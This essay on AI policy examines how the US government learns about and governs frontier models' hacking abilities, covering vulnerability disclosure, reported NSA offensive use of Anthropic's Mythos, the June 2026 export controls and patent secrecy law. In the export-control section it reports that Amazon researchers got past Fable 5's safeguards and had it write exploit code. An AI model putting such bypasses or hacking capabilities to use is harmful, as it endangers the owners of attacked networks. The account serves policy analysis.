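The exceptions are broad. A nondisclosure agreement with a company or a foreign partner can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw, and a classified annex contains further exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the method without the technical details. So an agency can use a capability without having the information the process is meant to review.

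The public knows little about the results. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the first official annual figures. Ten of these had already been through the process in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept them for a while. The figures do not include how many flaws it was still keeping.

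This is still more than China publishes, and American civilian departments at least get a vote. American companies have no general duty to report their security flaws to the government. But outsiders cannot check either country's claim that it puts defence first. In Britain, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, described a process similar to the American one in 2018. GCHQ also contains the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, so it has the same conflict of interest as the NSA.

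A flaw that an agency finds with an AI model should go through the American process like any other, unless a nondisclosure term in the developer's access agreement triggers an exception. The number of flaws may be the bigger problem, because a board that meets about once a month cannot debate thousands of them one by one. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-days in early evaluations, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). No published procedure covers the model itself, so if officials learn in confidence that a model is very good at hacking, no board with civilian members has to decide whether they may use it to hack.

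### The NSA's double role

General Joshua Rudd, who as NSA director judges which models are covered, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. There is a good reason to let him judge, since people experienced in breaking into networks are well placed to recognise models that can do the same. A lower threshold for coverage would give the NSA more models to exploit, but it would also give defenders more warning, so even a leaked list of covered models would not reveal which of these purposes motivated him.

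The Congressional Research Service describes the review period as time for agencies to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. A Semafor columnist went further, arguing that the framework's real purpose was to give the government a head start on what was coming, and that this could be valuable for both offense and defense. The order also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related flaws and threats, led by the Treasury with partners including the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse looks much like the arrangement Cary described as the American equivalent of China's system, except that companies contribute voluntarily.

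The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It also requires them to change their purchasing rules by early October so that they can adopt new models quickly from several suppliers. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to their own staff. Evidently the White House thought many officials were behind the public, even if a few NSA testers saw models early.

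The memorandum does not mention the test results that developers share under the order, and it neither requires nor forbids agencies to use them for operations. The order allows limits on how the government uses its early access to a model, but the memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. An agency could respect every limit on its test copy, learn from the test that the model was very good at hacking, and then buy the same model under a contract that gave the developer no veto.

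The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance. These safeguards protect Americans and American soldiers much more than they reassure a foreign government. The memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and its classified annex was due in early September.

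Some people outside government want the agencies to have even earlier access. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, notes that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside sees them, and estimates the gap at about two months in early 2026. It proposes that developers disclose such models to the NSA and other agencies as soon as a model matches the company's best. One reason is defensive, since a foreign spy might steal a model that American defenders had never seen. But the paper also calls hacking skills like those of Mythos "must-haves" for the security agencies. This argument makes it hard to separate a duty to report capabilities from a duty to supply them to the government.

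### What agencies have done with Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave about 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing, which aimed to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the users, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Most other users were scanning their own systems, but Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model.

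Two days later, Axios reported that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not have Mythos. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. The intelligence agency therefore had Mythos before CISA did. This may reflect weakness at CISA, which the administration had been shrinking for a year, more than a preference for offence. By June CISA was testing Mythos too, according to The Next Web.

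The claim that the NSA uses Mythos to attack foreign networks comes from a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use and adapt the model, and the NSA was using it "for offensive cyber operations". It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations, or whether any live operation used Mythos. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious account, in which the agency started with its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for flaws, and had only begun to explore offensive uses.

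In June the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them from all its customers. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. If Mythos 5 had been essential to live operations, the administration would probably have exempted the NSA from the start, but it may have acted before anyone checked whether the agency needed the model.

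The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said at a hearing on 11 June that Rudd had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Rudd has not confirmed this in public. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that the NSA declined to comment and that an unnamed official said Mythos had found some flaws within hours. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) noted that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

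Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, quoted Warner in an article and later regretted not adding caveats. He wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He also relayed an official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests before release, which gave him a reason to choose a striking example. Warner's account remains unconfirmed. The better-supported version is that the government's own testers used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government networks and quickly found some.

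The NSA was using Mythos before Executive Order 14409 existed, and its testers had access through a scheme for defenders, so the case does not show that a confidential report led an agency to use a model. It does show how easily an agency that runs both defensive and offensive programmes could move a model from one to the other.

### How to tell defence from offence

Supporters of early access can point to the same test of classified networks. The government found flaws in its own systems before a foreign intelligence service did, or at least before more of them did, and could then repair the flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives made a related argument when they asked the administration to lift its June restrictions. According to the Associated Press, they thought it dangerous to take good tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing.

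The specialists also wrote that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that they regularly used other models for the same work. If so, keeping flaws secret becomes less attractive, because others are more likely to find them too. In 2017 researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 6 per cent of a typical stock of zero-days within a year. An agency with 100 secret flaws would therefore expect outsiders to find about six of them in that time. If several countries ran similar models over the same code and the rate rose to 50 per cent, outsiders would find 50, and the agency's own country would be exposed to all of those until the agency told the software's makers. Better AI could therefore lead a sensible government to disclose its flaws, or a less patient one to use them sooner.

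A source close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that building an effective offence is the best way to build an effective defence, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. This is true of testing one's own networks, where a realistic attack is the whole point. But another source in the same report said that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. An intelligence agency can call that defence too, because it may learn there of attacks in preparation. Since 2018 Cyber Command has described operations in foreign networks as "defending forward". Officials' own labels are therefore little help, and it is better to look at what an agency does:

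| Evidence | Suggests defence | Suggests offence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs the model | On its own networks, or on others with their owners' consent | On foreign networks |
| What it does with new flaws | Tells the makers within days | Keeps most of them |
| Who else gets the model | CISA and infrastructure operators, at about the same time | Only intelligence and military hackers |
| How it adapts the model | To write repairs and detect intruders | To avoid detection and stay inside a network |

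Most of this evidence is secret, but some is public. Microsoft often credits whoever reports a flaw, and it has credited the NSA several times since January 2020, when the agency first accepted such credit publicly. If the NSA's testers were using Mythos mainly for defence, these credits should have increased after April 2026, as should the annual number of disclosures. An increase would not rule out offensive use, since the NSA could report some flaws and keep the most useful ones secret. The reported tests on Microsoft's systems are still a good case to check, because a flaw in Windows endangers both American and Chinese offices, and the tests were defensive only if Microsoft learned of the flaws they found.

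## How did government knowledge of frontier models lead to export controls on them?

A government that learns how well a model can hack may want to keep it from other countries, whether or not its own agencies use it. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from two new Anthropic models. The public record does not show that either restriction resulted from a developer's confidential report about its own model. The 2026 order followed a warning from another company, Amazon.

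### What counts as an export

An export control makes it illegal to send certain things abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that proposed the 2024 reporting rule, applies such controls to goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled blueprint to Berlin therefore counts as an export, as does shipping the machine itself.

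Sharing controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows it to a visiting colleague from Brazil, American law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, but it usually applies to people on work visas, so a company may need a licence before it can give some of its own staff the technology they need for their jobs.

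The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally sets controls through published rules, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it. In April 2025, BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. According to the National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's notice to investors that it would cost the company $5.5 billion.

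### The 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created an export category for model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category covered closed models trained with 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would presume against granting one outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad, if they used data centres built around American chips.

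The control exempted published weights and any closed model that had taken less computing to train than the largest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. Publishing a larger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models, apparently even if the open model was Chinese.

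The AI Diffusion Rule was meant mainly to keep American AI out of foreign military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS did not think any existing model met the rule's threshold.

That belief could have come from confidential reports. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement used the same threshold, so the Commerce Department should have heard of any model that reached it. But BIS could also have relied on public estimates of how much computing each model had used. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) attributes the rule to a "broad interagency process", which may well have included people who read the reports, though the record does not show that the reports influenced them. Officials could have written this rule without knowing what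 any model could do, because it was based on the number of computing operations rather than on test results.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS complained that the rule would have burdened industry, caused tension with the countries it placed in a second tier, and "stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally repeal the text, so the control on weights was still in the regulations, unenforced, when the Anthropic case began. The control would have been of little use in that case, because Anthropic was letting foreigners use a model that ran on servers without sending its weights abroad.

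### June 2026, day by day

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's scheme for defenders, could use it. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

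On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and this applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened the company with prosecution. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality and so had to switch both models off for everyone, including American customers.

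On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know what technical evidence he had, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. They requested an answer by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

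The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Although Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing a model, the Commerce Department had in practice imposed one for 18 days under a different law.

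### Two legal grounds, and a new idea of exporting

According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the first legal ground for the June letter is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section requires consultation and public notice, and the members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had met those requirements.

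The second ground is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave this concern some factual basis. However, the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner, as the letter did.

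Both grounds also depend on the claim that letting someone use a model is an export. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that a customer who uses software on somebody else's server receives no export, as long as the provider hands over no source code or technology. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights.

Members of Congress had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over this kind of service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. But in June, BIS acted as if it already had that authority.

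The government's reading can be defended. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that if access to a model counts as a deemed export, it resembles giving a foreigner controlled technical knowledge. A model that writes a working attack for its user arguably transfers more than a manual would. But the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and the letter did not name one. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. The end of the controls on Fable may have left the court with little to decide.

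### What set off the order

The warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with members of the administration. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models, so a wish to harm a competitor doesn't obviously explain the warning.

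Officials already knew a lot about the model from Anthropic, and that knowledge had not led them to block the launch. On 12 June they had new information about its safeguards, which came from Amazon. Amazon's finding was alarming only because of the hacking skills those safeguards were meant to restrict, and the government had learned about those skills partly from its own tests and Anthropic's briefings. Anthropic had also advertised them publicly, so it is impossible to say how much confidential reporting contributed to the export controls.

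David Sacks, the Trump adviser, gave the government's reasons on 13 June. He said that officials had told Anthropic about the problem, that Amodei had replied that it was not serious and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Sacks wrote that the company had put selling a consumer product ahead of safety. He denied that the quarrel with the Pentagon had played any part in the decision.

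Anthropic had published its objections the evening before, within hours of receiving the letter. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that no tester had found a universal method, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow weakness were enough for a recall. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a clear and fair procedure.

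At the end of June Anthropic published a comparison in which several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The models tested included a small one of Anthropic's own and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. If the comparison is right, the order did not keep anything Amazon's researchers had obtained out of China's reach. Anthropic chose the test and had a strong interest in this result, and the comparison does not rule out a more serious weakness that nobody had yet found. But Anthropic also reported that the government's own testers, at CAISI, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extremely strong. The testers apparently did not share the alarm, at least by the time the controls ended.

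Albergotti gives a further reason for the order, based on a single source. A person familiar with the matter told him that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised this in their talks about the order.

It would explain why the ban applied to foreigners, though. Banning foreigners is a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal can exploit the fault just as well. It makes more sense against a foreign government that wants to use the model or train its own on the outputs. But officials who wanted Fable 5 off the market by the weekend may have used export law because it was the fastest option they had.

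*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards that officials could have been applying. Under the first, which Anthropic's defence assumes, a government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models have it too. Hoefer takes the second standard more seriously than its critics do, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But almost every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Hoefer also thinks governments will drift towards the second standard because it is easier to apply than the first, which requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do.

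Better reports from home developers would help a government understand what its own companies' models can do, but comparing them with foreign models also requires good tests of the foreign ones. CAISI was already assessing both, although no published standard linked its findings to decisions about restrictions.

The order also increased confidential reporting. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It then promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, computing power for government research, quick notice of serious misuse, and its threat reports before publication. Much of this continued earlier cooperation, but some of it was new. The evidence that the control led to more reporting is therefore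 stronger than the evidence that reporting led to the control. Other developers could learn from the case that it is safer to tell the government about a weakness before a company such as Amazon does, or that they can lose their newest product within days once the government knows of a weakness.

### Macron and the off switch

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the week after the shutdown, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for lunch on 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron warned there that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. He added that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website.

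Macron tried to regain access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks on supplying the best models to Europe through trusted partners, and Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports that he expected results within weeks. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. As insurance, Macron also said France would put more money into its own AI industry, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek.

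That promise is the most direct, though modest, evidence that the shutdown pushed another state to build more AI of its own. Macron named the shutdown as a reason, but he had been pursuing the same goal for years, and in February 2025 he had announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. A fair test would be whether France's next budgets contain money it had not already planned.

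Other national programmes started before June, including those of the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Few of them could soon produce a competitor to the United States and China. The National Law Review cites estimates that those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. It also cites a Stanford count of notable models for 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and at most eight from any other country. Many "sovereign" models are adapted from American or Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the latest version of Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

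Customers who fear being cut off from a model have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the American or Chinese government decides. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many companies' models, and Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. But this trend was well under way before 12 June, and low prices explain much of it. OpenRouter's users are also mostly programmers who shop around, and they may not resemble a French bank or ministry. The published totals don't allow a comparison of non-American customers' choices in the weeks before and after the shutdown, which would be needed to show that the shutdown itself mattered.

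There is also little sign that the order changed anything in China. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products there, so Chinese customers had no lawful access before the order. Those who lost access were mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries, some of whom had been using the models to defend their networks.

### Policy on weights since June

The 2025 control on weights stayed on the books but unenforced for the rest of the summer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded in May 2026 that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review warned in July that the administration could revive the control just by starting to enforce it.

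BIS removed that possibility in November with an interim rule that took effect on the 19th. The rule repealed most of the 2025 framework, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new controls concern computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far less computing power than a frontier developer uses to train a model.

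The November rule and the June letter both restrict what a customer can do remotely. But the rule restricts how the owners of American chips may use them, which is a more familiar kind of control. It has also been published, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. A developer can read in advance how much computing it may sell to a Chinese customer, but it can't find out which capabilities would bring it a letter like the one Anthropic received, because BIS has published no equivalent rule for models.

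People still disagree about whether model weights need their own export control. The best argument for one is that a transfer of weights is permanent. Anthropic can close a suspicious customer's account, but it could never recover a copy of Fable 5 from a server in another country. However, developers of closed models already guard their weights as their most valuable asset and are unlikely to sell them to a Chinese rival, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The 2025 rule would therefore mainly have affected companies that wanted to run their own models in data centres abroad, often in friendly countries, though it could also have given them a legal reason to protect those copies better.

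Open weights are even harder to control. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so he looks for other points at which controls could work. Requiring a licence before publication would come early enough, but it might conflict with free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected too, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they are. An American licensing requirement also wouldn't stop the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing their weights.

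### Do such controls slow a rival or spur it on?

An export control can both slow a rival and prompt its government to spend more on catching up. Suppose a rival is eight months behind and advancing as fast as the leader. If a control makes it 20 per cent slower, the gap grows by 2.4 months in a year. If the rival's government spends enough to recover half of the lost speed, the gap grows by only 1.2 months. If it recovers more than the lost speed, the gap shrinks. The delay usually comes first, because a ban takes effect at once, while building factories and training engineers takes years.

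The American controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022, have both hindered Chinese AI developers and given China a reason to favour domestic chips. DeepSeek's reported failure to train on Huawei's chips suggests that the controls hurt. But Chinese officials would have had less reason to steer DeepSeek towards Huawei if American supplies had been secure. After Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies not to buy it. The authorities cited security risks in the chip, but Nvidia would have been an unattractive supplier anyway, because Washington had just stopped its H20 exports for three months.

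Models are easier to replace than chips. A company that cannot buy an advanced chip may find nothing close to it, but someone who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to the next-best model the same day, losing at most the difference between the two. The British estimate put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, so a foreign user without any closed American model would fall behind by roughly that much. A lag of that length matters a good deal to someone attacking or defending a network this month, but much less to a country planning for 2030.

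Denying access could slow a rival's developers more if they train their models on the outputs of American ones. How much they depend on this practice, called distillation, is uncertain and disputed. Even if they depended on it entirely, an 18-day suspension of the newest models could hardly have delayed them by more than 18 days. A lasting control might delay them longer, but only if it also blocked access through accounts in third countries.

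Friendly states may react more strongly than the rival, since they have more to lose and, unlike the rival, are not already doing all they can. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites to the list of controlled munitions, largely to keep American know-how away from China's rocket programme. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American companies lost sales, though other causes contributed, including a weak market. By the time Congress allowed looser controls in 2013, China had long been building capable rockets and satellites of its own.

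The June order was too brief to have such consequences by itself. It probably did little to speed China up, because Beijing had already spent years trying to reduce its dependence on American technology. Its larger effect may be on countries that had assumed they could always buy from American companies. Most of them cannot compete to build frontier models, but they can buy fewer American models and adapt more Chinese ones. That would help Chinese developers gain users, even if free downloads bring in little money.

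## Can a government keep secret what a developer has told it?

Export controls restrict a model, but a government may also want to hide what it knows about the model. It can keep its own documents secret fairly easily by classifying them and punishing officials who disclose them. Silencing the developer is much harder, because the company can usually publish its own test results. The main American law for silencing private inventors, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, covers only people who apply for a patent.

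### How a secrecy order works

An inventor who receives a patent gets the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return publishes how it works. A secrecy order suspends both halves of this bargain. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), described the procedure, which has changed little since:

1. Examiners at the Patent Office compare each new application with lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply.
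2. If an application matches, the Patent Office shows it to the agencies concerned.
3. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. When the government owns an interest in the invention, it is enough that disclosure might do harm.
4. The inventor may not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad without permission, and the Patent Office withholds the American patent.
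5. The order expires after a year, but the commissioner must renew it as often as the agency asks.

An inventor who breaks the order risks two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent. Inventors may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order was no longer in force by the time the Secretary decided. The committee also found that no court had reviewed whether an order was justified or whether the Act violates the right to free speech.

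The Act entitles inventors to compensation, a right that the committee called "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and ten had been denied. Large companies could afford to persist. In 1977 the government paid General Electric $400,000 for its past use of a radar invention that had been secret from 1941 to 1945. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, lost the interest of a financial backer when he received an order in 1956, and he never learned which agency had requested the order.

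At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A year later the total was apparently 6,543. That number comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, and is less certain than the official figures. But *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page since updated, gives 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals for the year, which exactly account for the increase.

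Most secrecy orders cover inventions in which the government has a property interest, often because it paid for the research. Patent officials call the others "John Doe" orders. These made up 76 of the 674 new orders in the five fiscal years to 2024, or about 11 per cent, and reportedly 18 of the 102 in 2025. Nobody publishes how many of the 6,543 orders in force are John Doe orders. If their share were the same as among new orders in the five years to 2024, there would be about 740, but agencies may withdraw them sooner than other orders.

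The NSA, which judges covered frontier models, requested only two of those 674 orders. The criteria for issuing an order are secret, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the orders concern AI.

### Secrecy in Britain and China, and for nuclear weapons

Britain's Patents Act 1977 works much like the American law. The Intellectual Property Office can forbid publication of a patent application if publishing it might endanger national security or public safety, and a minister must reconsider the ban within nine months and then every year. The maximum prison sentence for breaching the ban is also two years. Ministers may compensate an inventor for hardship but do not have to. The public safety ground could suit dangerous AI better than the American test does, but the British law also applies only once someone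 has filed a patent application.

Chinese law reaches further. Anyone who makes an invention in China must pass a secrecy check before seeking a patent abroad, and the state can grant secret patents, whereas the United States withholds patents on inventions it orders kept secret. More importantly, China's state secrets law covers secret matters in science and technology whether or not anyone applies for a patent. Rules from 2015 extend this to information whose disclosure would make the country's technology less competitive internationally. Officials could therefore probably declare an AI company's training method a state secret. Outsiders do not know whether they have, though the reported advice to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States suggests a similar concern about disclosure.

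The closest American equivalent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about how to design a nuclear weapon or produce its fuel is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". As the government reads the Act, a private citizen who works out a bomb design from published physics is not allowed to share it.

The government tried to enforce this rule in March 1979, when it obtained an injunction against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to ideas that private citizens develop without access to government secrets.

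This rule already affects one part of AI testing. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, to check whether Anthropic's models reveal weapon designs. If a model produces such a design, that output and any test report quoting it are probably secret immediately. No comparable law covers a model's hacking ability, so Congress would have to pass one for the same secrecy to apply.

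### The cryptography dispute

In the 1970s researchers at universities and private companies began to make advances in cryptography, which until then had been almost entirely government work. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt published methods that it could not break.

In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that barred him from discussing the invention with anyone except government agents. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the case, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He added that Davida would not have received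 an order if he had published in an academic journal.

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they also applied for a patent in October 1977 and received an unexplained secrecy order the following April. An internal NSA history, which a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that the agency's research and code-protection branches opposed the order. One official argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many unclassified systems used the same technique. But the Operations branch thought the invention dangerous, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted this order too, in October 1978.

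Inman wanted powers over cryptography like those the Atomic Energy Act gives over nuclear information, but he did not get them. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the Constitution did not allow officials to apply export rules to publications, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. Controls on cryptographic devices remained.

The NSA settled for voluntary review of academic papers. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended that authors send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and was to give reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee, but was free to publish regardless of its decision. Davida,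 a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein also warned that cryptography was an unusually easy case, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the subject.

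The review of AI models under Executive Order 14409 shares some of these advantages, since it is voluntary, involves only a few developers and relies on the NSA's knowledge of hacking. But an AI company that waits a month may lose its lead over a competitor, while a professor loses little by waiting a few weeks to publish. Companies therefore have a stronger reason than professors to leave a voluntary system, or to complain that others have not joined.

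The dispute was also about whom secrecy protects. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, argued in 1980 that the United States had the most to gain from strong public encryption because it was the world's most computerised country. Inman later accepted part of this argument. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that, in retrospect, he would have worried less about damage to the NSA's interception of messages and would have asked how quickly researchers could make their systems available.

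### What secrecy did to invention in the Second World War

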